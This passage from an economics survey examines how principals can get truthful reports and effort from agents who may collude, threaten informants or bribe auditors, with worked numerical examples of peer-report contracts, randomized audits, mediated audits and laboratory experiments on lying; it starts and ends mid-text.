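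$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 2.2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{2.2}{3.2}\approx 0.69 .$$

Anyone who thinks a month ahead is more patient than this.

A larger reward for informing helps only until the prize for low output reaches 9, because a prize above that would also reward false accusations. With a prize of 9, agent 2 gains about 7 from betrayal, but he still stays loyal if $\delta$ is at least 0.88. Chandrasekher argues that, in general, limited liability keeps the principal from offering a reward large enough to break up patient colluders.

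The agents could earn still more by taking turns as the informer. Both shirk, one praises the other and gets nothing, and the other accuses and collects 3.22, so each averages 1.61 per period. But the principal would see repeated accusations, whereas mutual praise looks the same as honest reports from two agents who both worked.

A known final period would solve the problem. Agent 2 has no future income to protect in that period, so he would accuse agent 1. Collusion would then fail in the final period, so he would have nothing to protect in the period before it either, and so on back to the start. Many jobs have no fixed end, but Chandrasekher's repeated contract creates one when output looks suspicious.

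1. In every period, the principal offers the peer-report contract, less a small participation fee.
2. It groups the periods into reviews, each longer than the last. The $n$-th review has $n$ batches of $n^4$ periods.
3. It compares the outputs in each batch with what full effort would produce. In the small example, it compares the share of high outputs with 90%. The team fails if the difference reaches $1/\sqrt n$ in any batch.
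4. If the team passes, the next review begins.
5. If the team fails, production stops for good at the end of the review. The agents then get only their outside option, and still owe the fee.

| Review | Periods in each batch | Share of high output at which the team fails | How often both could shirk and still expect to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 256 | 40% | 71% of periods |
| 25th | 390,625 | 70% | 29% |
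| 100th | 100,000,000 | 80% | 14% |

### Why collusion unravels

Suppose the team fails the second of 25 batches. Both agents see the outputs, so they know that production will stop at the end of the review whatever they do. Any plan to collude during the rest of the review must therefore have a last period. In that period, agent 2 would gain by accusing agent 1 and have nothing to lose. This rules out a last period of collusion, so the agents cannot collude at all.

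Patient agents also have little reason to collude in a short review, because the possible gain is small compared with a permanent loss. In a long review, frequent shirking causes an early batch to fail, which ends the collusion. Collusion is possible only in reviews of intermediate length, which are long enough to make it tempting but too short to detect it reliably. That range of lengths shrinks as the agents become more patient.

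Chandrasekher proves that contracts of this kind can bring everyone's average payoff as close as desired to the first best when the discount factor is close enough to 1. This holds in every perfect equilibrium, even the one that is worst for the principal. In the small example, the principal would keep almost 7 per period. The contract's terms don't depend on the discount factor, so the principal needn't know exactly how patient the agents are. A team may still collude to shirk and pass a review by luck, but such collusion becomes rare in later reviews.

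The theorem relies on several strong assumptions:

- The principal never renegotiates. A principal who has just closed a team worth 7 per period would badly want to forgive it. Chandrasekher also gives a version with temporary punishments, but their length depends on the discount factor.
- The principal and the agents are equally patient. If the principal were much more patient, the agents could work for years and then start shirking at a date too distant to matter to them but not to it.
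- Agents can lose a little money each period, since they must pay the participation fee.
- Agents cannot pay each other. If they could, they would share the informer's winnings even in the final period.

The reviews used in the proof are also too long to be practical. If both agents shirk one period in ten, the share of high output falls from 90% to 83%. The margin becomes narrow enough to catch this only at the 205th review, whose batches last almost 1.8 billion periods each. An ordinary statistical test could tell 83% from 90% within a few hundred periods, so a practical version could be far quicker, but the proof doesn't cover it.

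### When loyalty between agents helps the principal

Long relationships can also save the principal money. Anil Arya, John Fellingham and Glover (1997) and Yeon-Koo Che and Seung-Weon Yoo (2001) studied agents who watch each other but report nothing. The principal pays them for joint results and lets them discipline each other.

Glover's account of the 1997 model has two periods. In the small example, the principal would offer each agent a bonus of 1.43 in the first period and 2.5 in the second. The second period has two equilibria, worth 1.25 to each agent if both work and 0.50 if both shirk. The agents can agree that both will shirk in the second period if either shirked in the first. An agent who shirks in the first period while the other works then gains 0.43 but loses 0.75 in the second, so both work throughout. Expected pay over the two periods is 7.07, compared with 9 if the bonus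 were 2.5 in both. Pay can be lower because the equilibrium in which both shirk, which the principal earlier had to pay to remove, now serves as a threat.

If the relationship has no fixed end, Glover's formula for the smallest sufficient bonus becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.4+0.3\,\delta}.$$

The bonus falls from 2.5 for agents who care only about the present towards 1.43 for very patient ones. At $\delta=0.9$ it is 1.49, and total expected pay is 2.69 instead of 4.5.

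Agents this patient would collude under the repeated peer-report contract. They behave better here because their pay depends on output, which they can raise only by working, whereas they can give each other good reports without working. But both always shirking is also an equilibrium, and at a bonus of 1.49 it gives each agent 0.30 per period, only slightly less than the 0.34 each gets if both always work. Chandrasekher's contract is more complicated, but it doesn't depend on the agents choosing the better equilibrium.

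Mutual monitoring is also less effective when the second worker adds less than the first. In the earlier variant, where the chances of high output are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, if the bonus is below 1.67, very patient agents would rather take turns working than both work every time. The principal therefore has to pay each agent at least 1.67 instead of 1.43. Glover's example is students who take turns on group projects. A professor might require a presentation as well as a paper, so that everyone's effort is needed.

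### Threatening the informant

Collusion benefits everyone who takes part in it, but an agent can also silence a colleague by threatening her. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an agent who may misbehave, an informant who sees what he does, and a principal who can intervene. The principal first announces how likely it is to intervene if the informant accuses the agent, and how likely if she doesn't. The agent then threatens to retaliate against the informant if the principal intervenes. He can see whether the principal intervenes, but he never sees the informant's report.

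In one of the paper's numerical examples, the agent gains 5 from misbehaving and loses 10 if there is an intervention. He also loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to the informant. She gains 4 from an intervention against a guilty agent if she accused him, and 1 if she didn't.

Suppose the principal always intervenes after an accusation and never otherwise. An intervention then proves that the informant spoke. The agent can misbehave and keep her from reporting it by threatening her with harm slightly greater than 4. He loses nothing by making the threat, because he never has to carry it out.

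If the principal sometimes intervenes without an accusation, the informant can plausibly deny having reported the agent. To keep his threat credible, the agent must then retaliate after every intervention, including those the informant did not cause.

| Intervention after an accusation | Intervention without one | Harm he must threaten | His average loss if he silences her | His average loss if he lets her speak |
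|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 5.2% | 4.16 | 4.85 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.35 | 5.04 | 5 |

Misbehaviour pays if the agent can keep his loss below 5, so of these policies only the last deters him. Under that policy, an informant facing a threat of harm $r$ stays silent if

$$0.052\,(1-r)\ge 0.5\,(4-r),$$

which requires $r$ to be at least 4.35. Carrying out this threat would cost the agent 87, on top of the 10 he loses from the intervention itself, and he would have to do it 5.2% of the time.

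The principal therefore does better here by acting on only half of the accusations, because an intervention is then weaker evidence that the informant spoke. Most of the informant's protection, however, comes from interventions made without an accusation. A principal who acted on every accusation would need to raise the frequency of these interventions only from 5.2% to 5.4%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that a government might prefer to act on every accusation, so that nobody suspects it of shielding the corrupt.

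How often the principal must intervene without an accusation depends heavily on what retaliation costs the agent. An agent is unlikely to spend 87 to protect a misdeed worth 5. If retaliation cost him a tenth as much, the principal would have to intervene this way about 22% of the time.

Anonymity offers little protection when few people could have spoken. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that if a police officer misbehaves on patrol, only the other officer sees it. They suggest randomizing the complaint procedure. The informant privately chooses between two lotteries. To report misbehaviour, she picks the one that raises a flag half the time; otherwise, she picks the one that raises it 5.2% of the time. The principal intervenes whenever it sees a flag, without knowing which lottery she chose. It can still estimate how many informants complained. If 14% of the lotteries raise a flag,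 about 20% of informants reported misbehaviour.

The doubt that protects honest informants also protects malicious ones, who gain when the principal intervenes against an innocent agent. The principal also can't tell from a low number of complaints whether agents are behaving well or threatening informants effectively. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise the principal to create enough doubt that people start to complain, then raise the probabilities of intervening with and without a complaint proportionally. In their model, the proportional increase changes what informants say only if it changes how agents behave. If complaints then fall by 12 percentage points, misbehaviour has fallen by at least as much.

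Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one suggestive case from Britain, though they acknowledge other possible explanations for it. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only after a complaint, so a company under investigation could easily suspect its own auditor of complaining. The panel then began to examine a significant number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50, but the new policy may simply have made the panel better known.

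## What must the principal spend on monitoring when reports cannot be trusted?

If agents cover for one another or keep quiet under threat, the principal cannot base pay on their reports and must spend more to get them to work. It can pay for audits, and it can leave the agents a rent so that they have something to lose by shirking. If they dislike risk, it must compensate them for pay that depends on luck. It may also have to accept worse work, because agents distort whatever the contract measures badly. Spending more on one of these often saves money on another.

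### An audit contract for the small example

Suppose the principal ignores both reports and output and promises each agent a wage $w$. It audits each agent with probability $q$, at a cost of $k$ per audit, and withholds the wage if the audit shows that she shirked. An agent who works gets $w-1$, and one who shirks gets $(1-q)w$ on average. She therefore works if

$$w-1\ge(1-q)w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad qw\ge1 .$$

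The lowest wage that satisfies this is $1/q$, so each agent costs the principal

$$\frac1q+qk .$$

More frequent audits allow a lower wage but cost more. If $k$ is at most 1, the principal does best by auditing everyone and paying a wage of 1, which costs $1+k$ in total. If $k$ is above 1, the best audit probability is $1/\sqrt k$. The wage and the average spending on audits are then both $\sqrt k$, and the total is $2\sqrt k$.

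| Cost of an audit | Chance of an audit | Wage | Average spending on audits | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.27 | 89% | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 2.00 | 71% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The cheapest output bonuses cost 2.25 per agent, so audits are cheaper while $k$ is below about 1.27. But those bonuses leave a second equilibrium in which both agents shirk. Under the audit contract, an agent's pay doesn't depend on her colleague's effort, so a wage slightly above $1/q$ makes working her best choice whether or not her colleague works. Winter's unequal bonuses also rule out the equilibrium in which both shirk, for about 5.25 in total, and audits are cheaper than those bonuses while $k$ is below about 1.72.

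The principal can do better still by basing audits on output. Suppose it pays each agent 2 and audits both whenever output is low, but never when it is high. An agent who shirks while her colleague works faces an audit half the time and so loses 1 on average, which is enough to deter her. When both work, output is low only one time in ten, so each agent costs $2+0.1k$ on average. This is cheaper than output bonuses if $k$ is below 2.5, and cheaper than purely random audits if $k$ is above about 1.11.

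### Larger rewards and penalties, fewer audits

The audit contract leaves agents a rent when the audit cost $k$ is above 1, because the principal also pays agents it doesn't audit. It could instead pay only agents who pass an audit. If it audits with probability $q$ and pays $1/q$ after a clean audit, an agent who works receives 1 on average and one who shirks receives nothing. The total cost per agent is then $1+qk$, which falls towards 1 as audits become rarer. If the largest possible payment is 20, the principal audits 5% of the time, and an audit that costs 5 adds 0.25 per agent. Rahman's contract for monitors also relies on large, rare payments.

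Risk aversion removes much of this saving. Suppose an agent values a payment of $x$ at $\sqrt x$, and effort still lowers her utility by 1. A certain payment of 1 would compensate her. If the principal pays her only after a clean audit, the payment must be $1/q^2$, so average pay is $1/q$. The total cost is again $1/q+qk$, as under the flat wage, but the extra pay now compensates the agent for risk instead of giving her a rent. If audits occur 5% of the time, the principal must pay 400 after each clean audit, or 20 on average.

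Fines also reduce the need for audits. If an agent who shirks loses her wage and pays a fine of $F$ when an audit exposes her, the principal can pay a wage of 1 and audit with probability $1/(1+F)$. When an audit costs 2, a fine of 1 lowers the cost per agent from 2.83 to 2.00, and a fine of 9 lowers it to 1.20. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) gives a similar rule for taxes on profits. If a firm must pay four times the tax it evaded, a 25% chance of an audit is enough to deter it. The tax authority should audit a given report either with that probability or not at all. Penalties matter only if a government can detect abuse and enforce them, a condition that *Government Audits* models explicitly.

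When some agents lose less than others from being caught, the principal may do best to leave some of them undeterred. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers a firm that audits everyone at the same rate. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating and loses between 2 and 10 if exposed, with losses spread evenly across agents. Deterring one agent is worth 1 to the firm, and an audit costs 2. Auditing at a rate of 50% would deter everyone, but the audits would cost as much as the deterrence is worth. The best rate is 25%, which deters three quarters of the agents and leaves the firm with 0.25 per agent. The presence of some cheating therefore does not show that the audits are failing.

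### Which reports should the principal check?

Audits can also test what agents say about their private information. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tried to explain why payments under so many contracts don't depend on most of what happens. A bond pays the same whether the firm does well or very well, and an insurance policy with a deductible doesn't cover small losses. In his model, only the party receiving an income can see it, and showing it to the other party is costly. The parties agree in advance which incomes must be verified.

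The payment must be the same for all incomes that the principal doesn't verify, because otherwise the informed party would claim whichever of these incomes required the smallest payment. When the principal does verify an income, the payment plus the cost of verification must be lower than this fixed amount, or the informed party would never ask for verification. Townsend showed that, under certain conditions, the principal verifies only low incomes under the best such contract. This resembles debt, where the firm owes a fixed payment and is inspected if it defaults.

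Suppose a project earns between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. An investor puts in 2.8 and wants that much back on average. Each verification costs the investor 1.

| | Debt of 4 | 76% share of income |
|---|---|---|
| When the investor verifies | When income is below 4 | Always |
| Average cost of verification | 0.4 | 1 |
| What the owner keeps on average | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Under the debt contract, an owner who defaults hands over everything the project earned. She has no reason to claim an income below 4 when it is really higher, because the investor would check.

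Townsend himself noted that random verification can be better for both parties, which weakens this explanation of debt. The earlier example with easy and hard tasks, which cost an agent 1 and 2, shows why. Suppose the principal pays each agent the cost she reports, but pays nothing if an audit exposes a lie. Auditing every report of a hard task deters lying more than necessary, because a liar spends 1 on effort and gets nothing, while an honest agent breaks even. If the principal audits only half of these reports, a liar has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1, so she still gains nothing on average. Townsend also noted that if the penalty could be severe enough, the audit probability could be close to zero.

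Later work found that the optimal contract includes random audits. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a principal who collects money from an agent of unknown wealth. An agent who reports more wealth pays more and is less likely to be audited, because the principal's main concern is rich agents who claim to be poor. Efficient schemes generally also include rebates after an audit. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that in very general circumstances a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers who told the truth. A rebate after an audit goes only to honest taxpayers, while a lower tax for everyone who claims to be poor would also benefit liars.

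If several agents compete for one prize, the principal never has to check more than one of them. Suppose a firm has one machine to give to a team, and only each team knows how much it could earn with the machine. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) describes a rule that names one team as the favourite and sets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an inspection costs 1. If no other team claims more than 6, the sum of the two, the favourite gets the machine without an inspection. If another team claims more than 6, the machine goes to the team whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of inspecting it, and the firm inspects that team. A team gains nothing by exaggerating, because the firm always inspects a team that wins that way.

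### When a lie costs something to tell

Most of the models so far assume that a false report costs the agent nothing, but falsification often takes work, as when a manager hides income in a second set of accounts. If hiding a unit of income costs an agent 0.3, the principal can take up to 0.3 of each extra unit before she has reason to hide it. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, studied a risk-averse agent who can falsify a publicly reported income at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents all falsification sets a fixed payment at low incomes and a payment that rises less than one for one with income at higher ones.

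Preventing all falsification may not be worthwhile. Suppose an agent can add $e$ to output at a cost of $e^2/2$ and can pad her reported output by $h$ at a cost of $3h^2/2$. If she earns $\beta$ for each unit she reports, she chooses $e=\beta$ and $h=\beta/3$. The first bit of padding costs her almost nothing, so the principal can eliminate it only by setting $\beta=0$, and then she doesn't work. The surplus is

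$$\beta-\frac{\beta^2}{2}-\frac{\beta^2}{6},$$

which is highest at $\beta=0.75$. The agent then produces 0.75 and reports 1. The principal can work out how much she pads, so the false report doesn't mislead it. The loss comes from the 0.09 she spends on padding and the 0.03 lost because her incentives are weaker. The surplus is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if padding were impossible and zero if the principal insisted on honest accounts.

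Lacker and Weinberg also found that the optimal contract may involve falsification, though not at the highest incomes, and they give conditions under which it involves none. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that Myerson's version of the revelation principle still applies, so the principal needs to consider only honest reports to the mediator. Costly falsification is an action, like effort, rather than a free message to the mediator. An agent can honestly tell the mediator her income and then obediently falsify her accounts by the amount the mediator recommends.

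### Auditors who take bribes

An agent who would lose her wage for shirking would pay an auditor to overlook it. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, considered shareholders who can check on a manager with two kinds of auditor. An internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is costly but never colludes. They found that the best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random.

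Heavier penalties are less useful when auditors take bribes. A manager will pay up to the full penalty for a clean report, so raising the penalty from 10 to 50 also raises the largest bribe the manager would pay from 10 to 50, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree found that shareholders shouldn't seek maximum deterrence even if auditing is free and punishments have no limit.

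If every auditor is corruptible, the principal can use two of them to check each other. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) studied this case in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. Suppose a manager is hiding 10, so he can offer two auditors at most 5 each. If only one of them lies, the principal pays the honest one 6 and imposes a punishment worth 6 on the liar. One auditor's payoffs, apart from his regular wage, are as follows.

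| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the truth | 0 | 6 |
| He takes the bribe and lies | −1 | 5 |

Telling the truth is better in both columns. The auditors must not be able to talk to each other, and repeated dealings make collusion more likely. The reward also cannot exceed the 10 the principal recovers, or the manager and the auditor could arrange an exposure and share the profit.

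A second auditor doubles the cost, so the principal would prefer to send one only some of the time. Suppose it sends the second auditor half the time when the first reports nothing wrong, and raises the reward to 9. If the auditors never learn who is first, then in one equilibrium both take bribes. Each requires at least 3, and the manager can pay each up to 6.67. Heavier punishments don't help, because nobody exposes anyone here. Always telling the second auditor his position doesn't help either. He then wants 9 to stay quiet, but the first will lie for almost nothing, so the manager can still afford both.

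Kofman and Lawarrée have the principal tell the second auditor that he is second only some of the time, without letting the manager know. An auditor who learns that he is second knows that the first one lied, and can earn 9 by exposing him. The manager therefore doesn't know how much he needs to offer, and the first auditor risks punishment. If the principal informs the second auditor half the time, collusion fails as long as the punishment exceeds 21.

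### Why audit agents who are honest?

If audits deter everyone from lying and shirking, they never find anything. In *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement*, every profit report that the tax authority audits is truthful, and the authority does not audit the reports that understate profit. Once the reports are in, the authority could save money by cancelling the audits. But if firms expect it to cancel them, they have no reason to be honest. A principal that pays large rewards after clean audits has even more reason to cancel, because it also avoids paying the rewards.

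A contractual promise to audit at random 5% of the time is hard to enforce, because a court can hardly tell whether the principal keeps to that rate or whether its auditors look carefully. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, therefore assumes that the contract fixes only the payments and that the principal audits when it gains by doing so. Suppose agent 1 in the small example is sure to work, so that agent 2's effort adds 4 to expected output, and an audit costs 0.36.

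1. If agent 2 always worked, an audit would save the principal nothing. It wouldn't audit him, and he would shirk.
2. He must therefore shirk sometimes. An audit that catches him saves the wage $w$, so the principal is willing to audit if he shirks with probability $k/w$.
3. He is willing to work some of the time if the principal audits with probability $1/w$.
4. A higher wage reduces shirking, because the principal saves more by catching him. The total loss from wages, audits and missing output is $w+4k/w$, which is smallest at $w=1.2$.

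Agent 2 then shirks 30% of the time, and the principal audits it 83% of the time. Wages and audits together cost 1.2, and the lost output costs another 1.2. A principal that could commit to its audits would lose 1.36 in total, and one that used an output bonus would lose 2.25. Without commitment, audits are cheaper than the bonus only if an audit costs less than about 0.32, compared with 1.27 with commitment.

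Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, found a similar trade-off between efficiency and noncompliance when only the agent knows its production costs. The principal in his model audits more often than one that can commit. The principal in the example here audits less often, because it also pays a higher wage. Khalil's principal also asks a high-cost agent to produce more than it would ask for if it knew the agent's costs.

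Seeing output before deciding whether to audit can make the principal's commitment problem worse. The principal then has little reason to check a successful agent, who probably worked. If it checks only failures, an agent who shirks but gets lucky goes undetected, so the wage has to be higher. It will check successes too only if a caught shirker is paid so much less than an honest agent that an audit is worthwhile even when it is unlikely to find shirking. Strausz finds that a principal may therefore do better to decide whether to audit before it sees output. A principal that can commit never has this problem, because it can promise to ignore what it sees.

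### Keeping the principal uncertain

In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) proposes that the agent report to a mediator instead of the principal. The mediator then chooses a contract at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the principal doesn't know whether an audit would find anything.

The task is again equally likely to be easy or hard, and an audit costs 0.25. One contract pays 1 with no audit. The other pays 2, or nothing if an audit shows that the task was easy.

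1. The mediator gives the second contract to every agent who reports a hard task and to one in seven of those who report an easy one.
2. One in eight agents with the second contract therefore has an easy task. An audit saves the principal 2 one time in eight, which is exactly its cost, so the principal is willing to audit half of these agents.
3. An agent with an easy task gets 0 on average after the cost of effort under either contract, so she has no reason to lie to the mediator.

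With the mediator, a task costs the principal 1.571 on average. If the principal could commit to auditing half of the agents who report a hard task, the cost would be 1.5625, so the mediator removes almost all of the extra cost of being unable to commit. An agent with an easy task may lose her pay even though she told the mediator the truth, but the chance of being paid 2 makes up for this risk.

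In this example, the principal could do as well without a mediator if agents with easy tasks chose the riskier contract one time in seven. But Pollrich shows that letting agents choose from a menu of contracts is generally not the best policy. An agent who chooses at random must be indifferent between the contracts, whereas a mediator can also assign a contract the agent wouldn't have chosen.

The principal can also put someone else in charge of the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government can do as well as one with full commitment by delegating its tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on aggregate figures that everyone can see. A government that kept control of the audits and committed directly to the same figures would do worse.

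*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) considers a regulator who sets pollution standards and can inspect firms but cannot pay or fine them. If the regulator can commit to standards but not to inspections, it can give itself a reason to inspect by announcing that any firm claiming to need a lenient standard will face an impossibly strict one unless it is inspected. Without an inspection, the firm would close and the regulator would gain nothing, so the regulator inspects. This works only for inspections that are certain to follow a given report. The regulator therefore loses the savings from inspecting at random, as it would under full commitment, when it would also give firms found to be honest a more lenient standard.

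None of these remedies helps if the auditor can be bribed. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) found that an auditor who is fairly easy to corrupt can be useless to a principal who cannot commit in advance, however severe the penalties for fraud.

### Monitoring a large group

A principal might hope to save on audits by rewarding or punishing a large group together. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, show why this fails when each agent's result depends partly on luck. They measure the principal's information by its channel capacity, $C$, which is the most that its signals can reveal on average about the agents' individual results. For example, a signal that is only ever "high" or "low" carries at most one bit of information, however many agents there are. If $N$ is the number of agents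 and $\bar w$ is the largest possible reward, the agents behave almost as if they had no incentives when

$$\frac{\bar w^2C}{N}$$

is small. With a fixed limit on rewards, the principal's information must therefore grow in proportion to the number of agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky interpret this as a limit on how many subordinates a manager can motivate.

Suppose each agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if she works and 0.5 if she shirks, and working costs her 1. Everyone gets the same bonus if the number of successes is at least the number expected when everyone works. One agent's result rarely decides whether the group reaches this target, so the bonus must be large to make her effort worthwhile. It has to be about 19 with 100 agents and about 190 with 10,000. The principal pays it roughly half the time, so average pay per agent in the larger group is about 95. An easier or harder target doesn't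 solve the problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if average pay must stay within a fixed limit, the largest payment under a common reward has to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group.

Individual audits avoid this. If the principal audits one agent in ten and pays 10 after a clean audit, average pay per agent is 1 whether there are 100 agents or 10,000. But the number of audits rises with the size of the group, from 10 to 1,000.

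Similar results hold when agents motivate one another through repeated dealings, with patience replacing large rewards. A group can cooperate if it checks enough randomly chosen members in each period, but the threat of a general breakdown, such as a price war, is far less effective. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 members that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules may face searches, fines and even the loss of their farms.

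### Choosing whom to review

A principal that cannot review everyone may use performance to decide whom to review. Between 2007 and 2019, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services flagged kidney transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its Medicare contract. Outcomes improved, especially at the weakest centres, but some centres removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists and rejected high-risk kidneys.

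A centre can raise its survival rate by turning away high-risk patients, without treating anyone better. Suppose 80 of its patients each have a 95% chance of survival and the other 20 each have a 70% chance. Its expected survival rate is 90%, and turning the 20 away raises it to 95%.

Akin and Heumann (2026), in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, ask how a regulator should flag centres that can invest in better care or select healthier patients. The regulator sees only a centre's average survival rate and doesn't know how good the centre would be without either effort. Flagging is costly for both sides. In their model, the best policy never flags a centre whose quality would be high enough without either effort. Threatening to flag the best centres would make them invest more, but to preserve incentives the regulator would also have to flag all the weaker ones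 more often.

This policy still distorts what the best and weakest centres do. The best invest too little because they can avoid flags without trying harder. The weakest face a standard too demanding for them and meet it partly by turning patients away. Akin and Heumann compare the outcome with what the regulator could achieve if it knew how good each centre was but still couldn't control investment or patient selection. Their findings also apply to charter schools, which can raise their average results by choosing their students.

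## Do people report truthfully under such contracts?

A contract that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium can have other equilibria too. Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, ran a laboratory experiment to test what people do under such a contract. It pays two agents nothing when their reports disagree, so agreeing on a lie is also an equilibrium.

### When mismatched reports pay nothing

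Each group had two principals and two agents, who stayed together for 16 paid rounds. The principals paid the agents to choose certain actions, and neither principal could see its rival's final offer. Each principal's contract therefore contained two lists of payments. List A applied if both agents reported that the rival had kept to its announced contract, and list B applied if both reported that it had switched to a different offer. If the agents disagreed, the principal paid them nothing. The agents knew whether the rival had switched, but when list B was more generous, both could gain by falsely reporting a switch.

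The main treatment had 140 participants in 35 groups. One group's messages went missing, which left 34 groups to study.

| Pair of reports | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Both true | 67.3% |
| Both false | 6.6% |
| One true, one false | 26.1% |

About one report in five was false. Both agents lied more often than the 3.9% of cases expected if they had lied independently, so there was some coordination. But most lies were told when the other agent reported honestly, and then neither agent was paid. If a colleague is honest four times in five, lying raises an agent's expected pay only when list B is worth more than four times as much as list A, and the principals usually kept the two lists close in value. Honesty was therefore usually in the agents' own interest, so the experiment is weak evidence that people stay honest when they could earn more by lying.

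When both agents stood to gain from a joint lie, its probability rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Over the 16 rounds, agents also learned to match their reports more often, both on the truth and on the lie. Han and Leal estimate that if both agents always had a reason to lie, the probability of a joint lie would rise from about 9% at the start to just under 20% at the end. It would approach 40% in many groups and stay below 5% in the most honest ones.

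Agents in groups that managed at least one joint lie earned on average about 8% less than agents in groups that managed none, because groups that tried to lie together often failed. These agents could collude only tacitly, whereas colleagues who work together for years can talk and have far more than 16 rounds to practise. Because the groups never changed, Han and Leal cannot tell whether agents were learning about each other or about the game.

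Principals abandoned their announced contracts 33.8% of the time when the agents were human. In separate sessions, 74 participants acted as principals for computerized agents that always told the truth, and they abandoned their contracts 46.3% of the time. Han and Leal suggest, without testing it, that a principal may have kept its contract in the hope of a mismatch, which would let it get the agents' actions for free. Rasmusen's outsider, who collects the penalty when a team fails, has a similar motive.

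### Choosing between honesty and a joint lie

*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) provides a sharper test of how people choose between equilibria. Two workers each know whether they are experts or beginners, and the contract assigns tasks and salaries based on what they report. A third participant plays the principal and earns \$5 if the reports identify both workers correctly, \$3 if they identify one and \$1 if they identify neither.

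An expert always does best by telling the truth. A beginner gets \$4 if her colleague claims to be an expert and \$2 if her colleague claims to be a beginner, whatever she reports herself. If she falsely claims to be an expert, she gives her colleague \$2 at the principal's expense. Everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert, and the workers prefer the latter. The earlier contract that paid an agent according to whether her colleague reported an easy or hard task had the same weakness.

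Brown and colleagues use a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo to show that no redesign of the contract can remove the second equilibrium if the principal keeps exactly these assignments and wants honesty to be an equilibrium whatever the workers believe about each other. Under any such contract, beginners can send the messages that experts would send. Glover's remedy of slightly reducing the work of agents who report a hard task avoids this result only because it changes the assignments.

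The experiment tested two other remedies on 159 participants at Texas A&M University. The first changed the wording of the reports. In some sessions workers typed "Option A" or "Option B", and in others they typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The payoffs were identical, but a false claim was a lie only under the explicit wording. The second remedy let workers decline to answer. If her colleague declined, a beginner earned \$4 by telling the truth and \$2 by claiming expertise, so lying became a dominated strategy.

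The table gives the share of beginners who chose the truthful option.

| | Neutral labels | Explicit statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 20% | 65% |
| With the option to decline | 27% | 51% |

Explicit wording reduced the frequency of the workers' preferred equilibrium by 38 to 39 percentage points. The option to decline, without the explicit wording, reduced it by 11 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With two options, the wording also raised the principal's average earnings by \$0.90, from \$3.27.

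This result counts against theories that assume agents avoid dominated strategies. Lying was dominated in the sessions with the extra option, but colleagues declined to answer less than 5% of the time, so a lie cost a beginner only 5 to 9 cents on average. Agents may ignore margins of a cent or two, which several of the contracts above rely on in their cheapest form. Larger margins might work better, but they cost more.

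The wording also succeeded in a setting where beginners had little reason to lie. A beginner who lied helped her colleague but gained nothing herself, and because workers changed partners every round, she couldn't count on that colleague to return the favour. Other evidence suggests that people also give up money to avoid lying. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ninety studies, with about 40,000 participants, in which people privately observed something such as a die roll and reported it for pay. They gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In those studies, however, participants usually had no colleague to protect or rival to beat.

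### Rivals who judge each other's work

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied false peer reports directly. In 20 sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted every other student's envelopes and rated their quality on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the outcome later assessed all the envelopes, and the researchers used these assessments to identify false reports.

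Under the piece rate, a student earned \$1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Under the tournament, the best producer also received a \$25 bonus. Pay depended only on the supervisor's assessment in half the sessions, and on the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the seven other students in the rest. In a tournament with peer assessment, a student could therefore improve her chance of the bonus by reporting a count of zero for every rival.

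The averages below come from the 2007 version of the paper. It combines the two piece-rate treatments because their results did not differ significantly.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
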